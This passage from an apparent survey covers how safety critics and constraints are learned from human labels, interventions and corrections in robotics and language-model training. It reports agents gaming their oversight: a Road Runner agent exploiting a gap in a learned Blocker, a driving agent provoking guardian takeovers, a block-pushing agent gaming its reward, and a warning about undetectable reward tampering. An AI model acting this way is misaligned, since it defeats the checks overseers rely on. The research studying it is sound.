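In most of the experiments described so far, code supplied the labels instead of a human expert. The DSRL benchmark, for example, takes its constraint labels from the simulator's cost function, so they are free of the errors people make when they are tired or misread the rule. Haroon and Fleming (2026), in *Certified Safety Curation*, use this function as their "labeler" so that labelling errors don't affect their comparison of algorithms. This is a sensible way to test an algorithm, but it means published results on control tasks seldom show how a critic performs when people supply the labels.

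### What a wrong label does to a critic

Suppose an action makes a violation certain $n$ steps later. With $\gamma=0.8$, a critic trained on perfect labels scores the action $0.8^n$, so a filter with a threshold of 0.3 blocks the action if the violation is at most five steps away.

Now suppose the labeller misses a random share $p$ of the violations, but the recordings still end at those violations. In the training data, a missed violation is then indistinguishable from a run that ended safely, and every score shrinks to $(1-p)\,0.8^n$.

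| Violations without a label | 5 steps before | 4 steps | 3 steps | 2 steps | 1 step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 20%, at random | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 60%, at random | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| All violations of one kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With 20% of the labels missing, the filter first blocks the action four steps ahead instead of five. With 60% missing, it does so only one step ahead, which is too late for a robot that needs three steps to stop. More data of the same quality won't help, because the critic converges on the wrong average. But if the user can find $p$ by carefully rechecking a sample, they can lower the threshold to match. For $p=0.2$, a threshold of 0.24 restores the five steps of warning.

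In the last row, the expert never defined that kind of violation, so the filter never blocks such actions. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because they score the same as safe ones.

Random misses do less harm if the recording continues after the violation. Suppose a toppled block stays down, and the labeller misses each frame independently with probability 0.6. If the labeller misses the first frame, a label on a later frame soon follows. The average value at the moment of the fall is then $0.4/(1-0.6\times0.8)\approx0.77$, compared with 0.4 if the recording ends there, and the filter blocks the action four steps before the fall instead of one.

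False alarms can do more damage than misses. If the labeller wrongly marks a random share $q$ of the steps in a perfectly safe run, the average score settles at

$$\frac{q}{1-\gamma(1-q)}$$

For $q=0.08$ this is just over 0.3, so the filter blocks everything. There are far more safe steps than violations, and each false label also raises the scores of the steps before it.

Labellers may also disagree about the rule itself. In the earlier example, an arm squeezes a block against the wall of its tray. If 30% of labellers consider this a violation and each example has one labeller, the critic scores the squeeze at 0.24 one step ahead, and the filter allows it. If 60% consider it a violation, the filter blocks it up to three steps ahead. A majority vote would make the labels consistent. At 60%, this would give five steps of warning, but at 30%, every squeeze would be labelled safe, as if the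 rule had left it out.

### Mistakes, disagreements and omissions

Labelling the output of language models gives better evidence about human error, because no simulator can check whether text is harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren et al., 2026) distinguishes three reasons why labellers disagree. They may misunderstand the task or do it badly, for instance by judging a whole conversation when they should judge only the model's reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when a ban on offensive language doesn't specify whether a teacher may quote it. Or the labellers may disagree about what is harmful.

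Each cause needs a different remedy. Better training reduces mistakes and clearer wording reduces ambiguity, but when values differ, somebody has to decide whose view counts. To tell these causes apart, Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple model to each labeller's past answers, using a shared list of 483 concepts such as ammunition. The models predicted AI labellers' labels with more than 80% accuracy. Comparing the models shows which concepts different labellers treat as unsafe.

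Discarding disputed examples can make the data look safer than it is. *DisaBench* (2026), a test of how language models treat disability, reports an average agreement of 0.31 on whether a response was harmful, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity. Of the responses labellers agreed on, 17.5% were harmful. A further rater judged 57 of the 143 disputed responses harmful, or 40%. A critic trained only on the agreed examples would miss many of the harms that are hardest to recognise.

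Labels also depend on who gives them. In *ModelCitizens* (2025), a dataset of toxicity judgements, people outside a targeted group sometimes missed harm that members of the group recognised, and sometimes saw harm where members saw none. They more often missed harm in content about Asian people, and more often overestimated it in content about women or Jewish communities. Such errors are spread unevenly across the data, so a single correction to the threshold can't fix them.

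None of these checks will find a harm that the rating form has no place for. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, asked 637 people to rate AI-generated images for bias, sexual content and violence, and let them add comments. In some of the 5,372 comments, people described distorted faces as frightening or worried about a child hanging from a railing. Fear was the emotion mentioned most often, at 233 times. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent images, and the next largest share was about images rated as not harmful. Fear alone doesn't make an image unsafe, but a critic trained only on the ratings couldn't learn about these concerns.

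### Safe RLHF's cost model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons of its responses. Labellers who give one overall preference have to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) separates these judgements. Labellers first check each question and answer against 14 categories of harm, including hate speech, privacy violation, financial crime and self-harm, and mark the pair as safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. They then rank responses to the same question twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.

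The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and safe/unsafe labels train a cost model $C(x,y)$, which gives a number to a response $y$ to a prompt $x$. For a pair in which $y_w$ is the more harmful response and $y_l$ the less harmful one, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y_w)-C(x,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_w C(x,y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s_l C(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$, and $s$ is $+1$ for a harmful response and $-1$ for a harmless one. The first term teaches the model which response is worse, and the other two put harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it.

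Suppose both responses are harmful and the model gives them costs of 3 and 1. The comparison term is 0.13, and the two label terms add up to 0.36. Subtracting 4 from both costs leaves the comparison term unchanged, because the difference is still 2, but raises the label total to 4.36. Comparisons alone would therefore not define the boundary between safe and unsafe that a constraint needs.

Dai and colleagues want every response to have a cost of at most zero, but they train with a limit on the average cost, which is easier to enforce. A Lagrange multiplier adjusts the penalty during training. The costs are unbounded scores instead of probabilities, so very safe responses can offset a harmful one. For example, nine responses at −2 and one at +10 average −0.8, which meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues tightened the limit to −3 in the second and third rounds of training. According to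 *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), a 2025 successor called HC-RLHF replaces the limit on the average with a safety guarantee that holds with high probability.

In each of the three rounds, the latest model generated several responses to each prompt and labellers judged them. The researchers then trained new reward and cost models and fine-tuned the language model again. From the second round, they also wrote prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Collecting new labels each round meant that the labels covered the model's behaviour as it changed, which a fixed offline dataset can't do.

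On Dai and colleagues' evaluation prompts, the share of responses that labellers marked as harmful fell from 53.08% for the original Alpaca-7B model to 2.45% after the third round. Human judges also found the final model more helpful. Fixed penalties did worse at all seven weights tested between 0.01 and 100. A cost signal from an ordinary safe/unsafe classifier also did worse, which suggests that the rankings added useful information beyond the labels.

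Of about 200 candidate labellers, 70 passed a test that required 90% agreement with the researchers' answers, and the researchers rechecked at least a tenth of every batch to the same standard. Even so, the labellers agreed with one another on safety only 66.53% of the time. Agreement was 61.65% when they gave a single overall preference instead, so asking about safety separately helped a little.

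Checking labels against the researchers' answers catches careless labellers, but not harms that the researchers also left out. For instance, none of the 14 category descriptions mentions insecure code. The 2.45% has the same limitation, because it counts only what the labellers would mark as harmful.

### Forecasting harm from half a response

Safe RLHF's cost model scores a finished response, so it works like a classifier of violations. A safety critic for text must predict harm before the response is finished. Its state is the prompt and the text so far, its action is the next token (a word or part of one), and its value is the probability that the finished response will be harmful if a given model continues the text. No discount is necessary because responses end. Safe RLHF also estimates each token's effect on the final cost, but uses the estimate only to train the language model, not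 to block anything.

Labels on finished responses don't transfer easily to their beginnings. If a harmful answer starts with "The", marking every prefix as harmful would teach a critic to distrust the word "The". Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, avoid this by generating many possible endings. For each prefix, four language models write four continuations each. A judge model, Qwen3Guard, scores all 16 completed responses, and their average becomes the training target for the critic, StreamGuard:

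$$\hat v_t=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}O\big(x,\;y_{\le t}\,\Vert\,\tilde y^{(m)}\big)$$

Here $O$ is the judge's score, $M=16$, and $\Vert$ joins the prefix $y_{\le t}$ to the continuation $\tilde y^{(m)}$. The prefix "The" gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless, while "To build a bomb, first you must" gets a high target before any instructions appear.

The target depends on which models write the endings, just as the risk of a step in the corridor depends on the policy followed afterward. If the four models usually refuse to continue a dangerous prefix, the critic will score it as safe, even though a less cautious model might complete it. Sixteen endings also give only a rough estimate, with a standard error of about 0.125 if the true risk is 0.5 and the judge's scores are all 0 or 1.

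On a test of 813 unsafe responses, the largest version of StreamGuard flagged 92.6% in time and missed 4.9%. A comparable model trained to detect the point where text becomes unsafe flagged 89.9% in time and missed 7.9%. Their false-alarm rates on harmless responses that resembled harmful ones were almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. A flag counted as in time if it came by the end of the first sentence that labellers had marked as unsafe, so most of that sentence could already have appeared. The test therefore does not measure how often StreamGuard flags a response before harmful text appears.

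*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses such a forecast as a filter. A small network reads the language model's internal activations and estimates $V_t$, the probability that the finished response will be safe. When the language model proposes a token, the filter rejects it if $V_t$ would fall below a threshold $c$, and the model proposes another. If every proposed token is rejected, the filter picks the one with the highest value.

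Their main guarantee concerns needless interventions. If the values are exact, the share of safe responses that the filter would alter is at most

$$\frac{c}{1-c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1-p(X)}{p(X)}\right]$$

where $p(X)$ is the unfiltered model's probability of answering prompt $X$ safely, and the average is over prompts whose responses turn out safe. If $p$ is 0.9 for every prompt and $c=0.3$, the filter alters at most 4.8% of safe responses. For estimated values, Einbinder and colleagues restore the guarantee by choosing the threshold with a separate set of safe responses. It puts no limit on the number of harmful responses that get through.

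They also added random noise to the network's estimates. When the noise was as large as the normal variation in the estimates, the share of harmless responses on one dataset fell only from 93.5% to 92.5%. On another, it fell from 93.5% to 85%, compared with 76% without a filter. These results used permissive settings, which let the filter alter up to 45% of safe responses on the first dataset and up to 85% on the second.

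The noise also changed at every token and so partly cancelled out, unlike the labelling errors of a judge that consistently misses one kind of harm. The test couldn't detect errors of that kind, because the same language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, supplied the training labels and judged the results.

*ForeSight* (2026) uses the language model's activations after the first token of a response to predict whether the whole response will be harmful. The labels again come from an external evaluator that reads the finished response.

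### A certificate for the training data

People who can't write a cost function or label every step consistently may still be able to tell which of two short clips looks safer. Haroon and Fleming's method, certified safety curation, needs only such comparisons and 200 yes-or-no answers about whether a whole episode exceeded its cost budget. It uses these labels to select safe recordings, which a policy then imitates.

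A network trained on the comparisons gives each state a safety value, and a recording's score is the average over its states. The method starts with the 15% of recordings that score highest and uses the labelled episodes among them to test whether more than a share $\alpha$ of the selection could be unsafe. If the test rules this out, the method lowers the score threshold to include more recordings and tests again, until a test fails. It then certifies the last selection that passed.

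With $\alpha=0.25$ and a permitted error probability of $\delta=0.1$, about 30 of the 200 labelled episodes fall in the top 15%. The method issues a certificate only if at most four of them are unsafe, because if the true unsafe share were just over 25%, the probability of seeing four or fewer would be slightly below 10%. If five are unsafe, the method returns a cautious selection without a certificate.

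Over the random choice of the 200 episodes, the method has at most a 10% probability of certifying a selection with more than 25% unsafe recordings. The certificates it does issue can still be wrong more than 10% of the time. For a simulated four-legged robot, the method issued a certificate in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and every one of those certificates was wrong. Haroon and Fleming therefore recommend reporting the estimated chance of certification along with the certificate.

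The guarantee also applies only to the training data. The policies stayed within the cost budget in 12 of 15 DSRL tasks, but only 4 of those 12 had a certificate. With a swimming robot, 14.5% of the selected recordings were unsafe, well below the 25% limit, yet the policy's cost was 59 against a budget of 20. Even policies that imitated only recordings within the budget exceeded it in three tasks.

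The certificate can still be useful to other methods. When Haroon and Fleming trained the Constrained Decision Transformer on certified selections, all 36 runs stayed within the budget, including those on the two navigation tasks, where the same method trained on the full data had exceeded it by nearly half. The comparisons improved safety only slightly, since a classifier trained on 200 labels alone led to safe policies in 11 tasks instead of 12. Their advantage is that they leave all the labels free for checking the selection.

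In Haroon and Fleming's tests, errors in the comparisons made the selection less accurate but produced no false certificates. The guarantee depends on the 200 answers being correct. If a person misses a fifth of the unsafe episodes at random, a selection certified at 25% unsafe episodes could actually contain about 31%. If the budget leaves out a kind of harm, episodes that contain it count as safe.

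### A safety rule shared by a crowd

People who compare recordings often judge safety and success at the same time. One person may prefer a fast car and another a slow one, but neither wants the car to hit a pedestrian. Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, try to extract the shared rule from these mixed judgements without asking separate questions as Safe RLHF does.

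One model treats each person's reward as a personal part plus a shared penalty of $-K$ for every unsafe step. The personal rewards of two recordings of $L$ steps can differ by at most $2L$ times the largest personal reward for a single step. If $K$ exceeds this amount, everyone prefers any safe recording to any unsafe one, and a single reward model trained on unlimited comparisons would rank them the same way. This result holds only for rules that everybody shares. The model treats a harm that only some labellers recognise as a personal preference, even if those labellers are right.

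The reward model also learns the crowd's goals. Lin and Brown prove that if one group supplies a large enough share of the comparisons, the model's ranking matches that group's completely. With 100 recordings, the required share is 99% if the group ranks two disputed recordings next to each other. But in their experiments, the bias was already visible when one group supplied ten times as much data as each of the others. An agent that combined this reward with a new task's reward did poorly on tasks that the majority didn't favour.

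Lin and Brown instead learn a set of skills. A network infers from each person's comparisons what kind of behaviour that person wants, and a policy learns to produce it. For a new task, a second policy chooses among these skills at every step to earn the task's reward. Its reward includes no safety penalty, but if all the skills avoid unsafe actions, any combination of them should too.

In six simulated tasks, the two versions of this method had on average 2% and 3% of the safety cost of an agent that only pursued the task. They earned 92% and 93% of the reward of a method given the true safety rule. Adding the crowd's reward to the task reward with equal weight gave 5% of the safety cost and 82% of the reward. The simulator generated all the preferences from known rewards. When Lin and Brown flipped some of these preferences at random, the agent became less safe but earned almost as much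 reward, so a user who watched only the reward wouldn't notice the drop in safety.

A small language test used one question and two simulated users, who both rejected harmful answers but ranked the safe ones differently. The average safety cost fell from 0.24 to 0, and the task reward from 0.95 to 0.75.

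## Learning constraints while the agent acts

In Safe RLHF, labellers judged new responses in every round of training, so their labels covered the model's latest behaviour. A robot can learn from people in a similar way, but it may do damage before anyone judges its behaviour. Online methods therefore depend heavily on the source of the warning, which can be the agent's own accidents, a person who stops the agent, a person who comments on its behaviour, or a person who judges behaviour that hasn't happened yet.

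### Why an unaided agent must sometimes fail

Suppose an agent knows nothing about a certain lever, and the only sign of danger is a failure signal after an accident. In world A, the lever opens a shortcut. In world B, it causes an accident. The worlds are otherwise identical, so until the agent pulls the lever, it makes the same observations and behaves the same way in both. If $p$ is the probability that it ever pulls the lever during training, then

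$$\mathbb{P}(\text{accident in B})=p,\qquad \mathbb{P}(\text{shortcut never found in A})=1-p$$

The two probabilities add up to 1, so no learning algorithm can make both small. An agent that tries ten unrelated levers will have ten accidents if all of them are dangerous.

*Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) also argues, informally, that without prior knowledge, an agent with no model of its environment avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it or a similar one. This explains why the conservative critics of Bharadhwaj and colleagues still allowed failures early in training.

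The argument fails if the agent has any knowledge that distinguishes the two worlds before it pulls the lever. Saunders and colleagues mention three sources of such knowledge:

- In a simulator, the agent can pull the lever harmlessly. But the simulator has to be accurate, and people's reactions are especially hard to simulate.
- Human demonstrations can give the agent a safe initial policy. It may still make dangerous mistakes when it departs from them, or when further training changes the policy.
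- A world model learned in safe regions may predict the danger, much as chemists avoid some chemicals that nobody has ever been exposed to.

*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) lists the assumptions behind other methods of safe exploration, including a set of known unsafe states, a safe policy to start from, extra training tasks, and an environment that changes smoothly. As an example of smoothness, the designer may know that each extra millimetre of push tilts a block by at most 2 degrees. If a push has tilted the block by 5 degrees, the arm can extend it by just under 5 millimetres without reaching the 15-degree limit. The tilt must be measured, because a yes-or-no failure signal doesn't show how close the block is to the limit.

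One accident per hazard is the theoretical minimum, but an agent can have many more. In one of Rahtz and colleagues' simulated tasks, a standard agent fell off a cliff more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge.

### A person who blocks the action

Human intervention reinforcement learning (HIRL), a method from Saunders and colleagues, puts a person between the agent and its environment. The person sees the current state and the agent's proposed action. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substitutes a safe one and the agent receives a penalty. The system records each state, the proposed action, and whether the person blocked it. A neural network called the Blocker then learns to imitate these decisions and replaces the person.

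Most safety critics are trained on labels that mark constraint violations, so the critics must learn to predict which actions lead to one. When a person blocks an action, they make that prediction themselves, before any violation has occurred. Blocks therefore provide examples of dangerous actions without accidents, but a person can only block an action once they see the danger.

Saunders and colleagues tested HIRL on three Atari games. They chose catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the supervisor didn't need to be good at the games. Two of the researchers supervised for about four and a half hours per game.

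| Game | Forbidden outcome | Result with HIRL |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pong | The paddle moves close to the bottom of the screen | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | No catastrophes |
| Road Runner | The character dies on Level 1 | Deaths per frame fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 |

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game.

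In Road Runner, an agent can collect more points by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level. An early version of the Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to walk along the top of the screen and wait in the corner for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker probably failed because that position looked different from its training examples. The policy exploited an error in the function meant to restrain it, as can happen with an offline critic.

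Some training labels were also wrong. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 frames and retrained the Blocker. The death rate then fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

The Blocker has to stay on even after the agent has learned the game. Agents trained without it received large penalties for catastrophes but never entirely stopped causing them. In Pong, even an agent that had mastered the game with the Blocker on still attempted the forbidden move about once every hundred episodes. Its probability of choosing a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and three in ten. The attempts stopped completely only when the researchers froze the policy and made it always choose its most probable action. They conclude that the agent was forgetting the danger as it continued to learn.

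Human supervision is expensive because most of the frames a person watches are safe. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time required as

$$C=t_{\text{human}}\times\rho\times N_{\text{cat}}$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the Blocker needs, and $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic example. In Pong, these were 0.8 seconds, 120 and 166, which gives about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, $\rho$ rose to about 100,000. Collecting the same 120 examples from such an agent would have taken about 110 days.

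So training the Blocker takes more human time when the agent is safer. An expert can avoid this by staging violations. In Recovery RL's dataset from the physical robot, about one state in nine was a violation. At that ratio, the Pong supervisors would need roughly 15 minutes to collect 120 violations, although the Blocker might then need more safe examples.

The supervisor in HIRL has to watch every frame and recognise an imminent catastrophe before the action takes effect. Saunders and colleagues slowed the games down to allow this, but nobody can slow down real traffic. A car at 20 m/s travels 16 metres in the 0.8 seconds a supervisor might need to judge a situation. In the earlier example, where the car needs 25 metres to stop, the supervisor would therefore have to notice the barrier at least 41 metres away.

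### A guardian who takes the wheel

Expert Guided Policy Optimization (EGPO) uses a guardian that takes control and shows the agent what to do. In *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) compare the guardian to a driving instructor. In their main experiments, the guardian was an expert policy they had already trained in simulation.

Let $\mathcal{E}(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the expert would take action $a$ in state $s$. The guardian allows the agent's action if this probability is at least $\eta$, and otherwise acts in its place. This rule treats actions the expert is unlikely to take as dangerous, so the guardian may override an unusual action that is safe.

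Suppose the expert's probability of acting unsafely is at most $\epsilon$ in every state. If there is a finite list of actions, any action that the guardian allows has a risk of at most $\epsilon/\eta$, because the expert itself takes that action with a probability of at least $\eta$. The expert's own actions add a risk of at most $\epsilon$. Peng and colleagues' bound on the discounted sum of failures during training contains both terms and a third:

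$$\hat V\le\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1+\frac{1}{\eta}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}K'_{\eta}\right)$$

Here $K'_\eta$ is the largest number of actions allowed in any state. A higher $\eta$ makes the guardian stricter, which lowers the bound but gives the agent less freedom to explore.

With $\gamma=0.99$, $\eta=0.05$ and $K'_\eta=1$, the bound is about $12{,}000\,\epsilon$. The discounted sum can't exceed 100 in any case, so the bound is informative only if the expert fails less than once in 120 actions. For the bound to guarantee a sum of at most 1, the expert would have to fail at most once in 12,000 actions.

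The agent can also learn to depend on its guardian. If the expert drives well whenever it takes over, the agent can earn high rewards by provoking takeovers. EGPO therefore limits the number of takeovers with a Lagrangian penalty and trains a critic to predict how many will follow an action. This critic resembles a safety critic, but its labels mark interventions instead of violations. Without the penalty, the agent learned to drive straight towards the edge of the road and completed none of the test drives.

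Peng and colleagues trained the agent on 100 simulated road scenes for about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving, then tested it without the guardian on 50 new scenes. It reached its destination in 85% of drives, with 0.56 collisions per drive. The expert reached it in 86% of drives, with 1.26 collisions per drive. The best safety-constrained method without a guardian reached it in 65% of drives, with 2.21 collisions per drive.

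The agent had almost no collisions during its own training, but this excludes those the expert policy had learned from. When Peng and colleagues used weaker experts, which completed only 60% or 30% of test drives, the agent had more collisions during training and earned less reward.

In a small trial on a single map, a person supervised the agent with a steering wheel and pressed a paddle to take over. The agent reached a 90% success rate after 15,000 steps, or about 50 minutes of driving. A constrained method without a guardian needed 185,000 steps for similar results. The person has to see the road and traffic as a driver would, react before a crash becomes unavoidable, and drive well enough to escape. HIRL's games required less skill from the person, because recognising the danger was nearly enough.

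Later work on human involvement includes *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025) and *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (2025). FARL and SEVI, both from 2026, rely on a learned recovery policy to react in time, which reduces the need for a person to do so.

### Judging runs between rounds of training

Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF) removes the time pressure by asking for feedback after a run ends. The method, described in *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024), alternates between collecting runs with the current policy and having an evaluator label some of them. The evaluator watches a complete run, then marks each segment as unsafe if it contains at least one unsafe state. RLSF learns a cost function from these labels and uses it to improve the policy.

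A long segment requires only one answer, but the answer doesn't identify the unsafe step. RLSF gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. If $d_g$ and $d_b$ measure how often a state-action pair occurs in safe and unsafe segments, the best estimate of the probability that it is safe is

$$\hat p=\frac{d_g}{d_g+d_b}$$

RLSF assigns a cost of 1 if this estimate is below one half. If all answers are correct, an unsafe pair never appears in a segment marked safe, so with enough data RLSF always recognises it. However, RLSF may also classify safe pairs as unsafe. For example, if every run starts with the same harmless step and each run is judged as a single segment, that step gets a cost of 1 when 60% of the judged runs contain a violation.

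These errors make the policy too cautious, and it may not collect the data needed to correct them. Chirra and colleagues explain that the policy goes where the learned cost is too low, so the evaluator can correct the mistake, but it avoids places where the cost is too high, so those mistakes can persist. When they kept only recent feedback, the policy became too cautious, probably for this reason and because the classifier forgot earlier feedback.

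To save the evaluator's time, RLSF sends them only runs that contain at least $e$ new states. It converts each state into a short binary code that similar states tend to share, and counts a state as new if its code hasn't appeared in any earlier feedback. The published pseudocode reverses this test and counts only states that have appeared before. If implemented literally, it would never collect any feedback, because no state has appeared in feedback at the start.

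As the policy stabilizes, fewer runs qualify, so the number of queries falls without a preset schedule. In a test with about 2,000 queries per method, this selection rule worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing the runs the classifier was least certain about.

The number of runs shown to the evaluator ranged from about 650 for a swimming robot to 7,900 for a robot avoiding obstacles. For the swimmer, each run of 1,000 steps needed only one label. In the obstacle task, contact with a hazard was so brief that RLSF needed a label for every step, or 7.9 million in total. At 0.8 seconds per label, a person would need 73 days without a break. Chirra and colleagues used a script with access to the true cost function as the evaluator, so their results don't reflect the labour or errors of human labelling.

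In 7 of 11 benchmark tasks, RLSF with this feedback came within about 80% of the performance of the best run of a method that was given the true cost. The learned cost also transferred to a different robot. Chirra and colleagues trained it with a simple point-shaped robot, leaving out measurements of the robot's own motion, then used it to train a four-legged robot. In a circling task, the four-legged robot violated the constraint on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% when trained with the true cost, but earned about a quarter less reward.

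The evaluator in RLSF must be able to recognise a violation in a recording but doesn't have to react quickly. The drawback is that RLSF learns what is forbidden from runs in which nobody stopped the agent from doing it.

### Corrections that narrow down the constraint

A person who sees a robot drifting towards danger may know which way it should go without being able to define the constraint. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) learn from the direction of corrections such as "left" or "up" and ignore their size. The robot uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again.

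Let $\xi$ be the robot's current plan. The unknown constraint has the form

$$g_\theta(\xi)=\phi_0(\xi)+\theta_1\phi_1(\xi)+\dots+\theta_r\phi_r(\xi)\le 0$$

The designer chooses the features $\phi$, and the robot has to learn their weights $\theta$. At the start, the possible weights fill an $r$-dimensional box. With two weights, the box is a rectangle, and each point in it represents one possible constraint.

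The robot chooses a plan that keeps the following quantity low:

$$B(\xi,\theta)=J(\xi)-\mu\ln\big(-g_\theta(\xi)\big)$$

where $J$ is the cost of the task and $\mu$ sets the weight of the safety term, which grows without limit as the plan approaches the boundary. Xie and colleagues assume that a correction in direction $a$ would, on average, lower $B$ under the person's true constraint. They also assume that the person intervenes while the plan is still safe. The true weights must then satisfy two conditions:

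$$-g_\theta(\xi)\,\langle a,\nabla J(\xi)\rangle+\mu\,\langle a,\nabla g_\theta(\xi)\rangle\le 0,\qquad g_\theta(\xi)<0$$

Both conditions are linear in $\theta$, so in two dimensions each one rules out everything on one side of a straight line across the remaining region. The first line always passes through the robot's current weights, because the robot has already minimised $B$ for those weights and a small change in any direction makes no difference to $B$.

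The robot therefore chooses weights near the middle of the remaining region, so that any correction removes a large part of it. More precisely, it uses the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside. Each correction then removes at least a fraction $1/r$ of the volume. If the acceptable weights include a ball of radius $\rho_H$, the number of corrections needed is at most

$$K=\left\lceil\frac{\ln\big(\tau_r\rho_H^{\,r}/V_0\big)}{\ln(1-1/r)}\right\rceil$$

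where $V_0$ is the volume of the initial box and $\tau_r$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $r$ dimensions.

In a simulated pendulum task with two weights, the box had an area of 64 and the acceptable region had a radius of 0.02. The formula gives a limit of 16 corrections. Xie and colleagues report 17.28, apparently because they left out the factor $\pi$. The robot needed 11.8 simulated corrections on average, while a method that also used the size of the corrections needed 240. For a simulated arm with five weights, the formula gives a limit of 69, and the robot needed 25 to 30.

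Xie and colleagues also tested the method with 15 people. In two simulated games, participants used a keyboard to guide a drone through a gate or a robot arm through a slot. They succeeded in 89% of trials in each game, with about 16 corrections per successful trial. They then pushed a real robot arm to teach it to pour water into a sink as it moved. They succeeded in 84% of these trials, with about seven corrections on average.

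An online learner has its own coverage problem, because people can correct only what the robot tries to do. The drone learned only the top edge of the gate. All its targets were above the gate, so it rarely approached the lower edge and received few corrections there. Xie and colleagues expect it to fail if a new target is below the gate.

Wrong corrections were the main cause of failed trials. A single wrong correction can remove the true constraint from the region of possible weights, and later corrections can't restore it. A late correction can do the same even if its direction is right, because the method assumes that the robot's plan is still safe when the correction is made. If the true constraint lies outside the initial box, the estimate moves towards the edge of the box, and the algorithm uses this movement to detect that the box or the features were badly chosen.

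The person needs to see where the robot is heading and which direction is safer, but doesn't have to judge the exact distance or correct every mistake. They have to make the correction before the plan becomes unsafe. If they don't, they can press an emergency stop and restart the robot from a safe position.

### Judging behaviour that has not happened

Rahtz and colleagues asked people about imagined behaviour before the agent acted in the real environment. They used ReQueST, which Reddy and colleagues introduced in 2020 and tested in simple two-dimensional tasks. Rahtz and colleagues applied it, with feedback from real people, to a three-dimensional world in which an agent collects apples. In one version of the task, the agent must not fall off the edge of a platform.

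1. Twenty contractors explore the environment, trying to stay safe.
2. A dynamics model learns from their recordings to predict what the agent would see after each action.
3. The model generates short video clips of imagined behaviour. A person draws a curve for each clip to show how good or bad each moment is, with negative values near danger.
4. A reward model learns from these curves. The system then generates clips that this model rates as especially good or bad, and the person judges those too.
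5. The agent uses both models to plan its actions in the real environment.

The extra clips in step 4 are meant to expose mistakes in the reward model that the agent might otherwise exploit. If the model wrongly gives a high score to walking off the edge, the search for high-scoring behaviour may produce a clip of it, and the person can correct the score before anyone falls.

The contractors spent 160 hours exploring, and the person judging the clips spent 10 hours on 700 clips. Each clip covered less than a second of play but took about 50 seconds on average to judge. That would be far too slow for someone overseeing an agent as it acts, but ReQueST doesn't need judgments in real time.

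In the cliff task, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls during training than the standard agent, and all the falls with ReQueST were mistakes by the contractors. The added safety reduced performance somewhat, since the ReQueST agent typically collected two of the three apples and the standard agent collected all three.

Rahtz and colleagues also repeated the process without any recordings that contained a fall, and the agent's safety changed little. This is surprising, because other world models trained without failures have predicted failures very inaccurately. A likely explanation is that people gave low scores to positions near the edge, so the agent turned back before the model had to predict a fall.

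In another version of the task, the agent's reward depended on the distance between two blocks. The standard agent pushed the blocks apart to keep its reward high and collected hardly any apples. ReQueST takes its rewards from human judgements instead, and its agent was the only one that could do the task, although it still sometimes touched the blocks.

The evaluator must recognise unsafe or nearly unsafe states in the imagined video, so the dynamics model has to produce clear and accurate images. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup over a stone floor, where a tiny change in grip could break the cup. They suggest practising with plastic cups, hoping that the model will generalise. They also warn that future AI systems might tamper with their rewards in ways that people can't recognise, even with unlimited time.

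## Whether an offline critic needs correction online

Online feedback costs human time, violations or both, so it is worth having only if an offline critic makes mistakes that nothing cheaper can fix. The argument against relying on an offline critic alone has four premises:

1. The critic is accurate only where its data reach.
2. Training a policy against the critic moves the policy away from those data.
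3. The critic's errors there are not reliably on the cautious side.
4. Only labels from states the policy itself reaches can correct them.

If all four hold, the policy will eventually favour an action whose risk the critic underestimates, and nobody will notice until it causes a violation.

### What it costs to reject a premise

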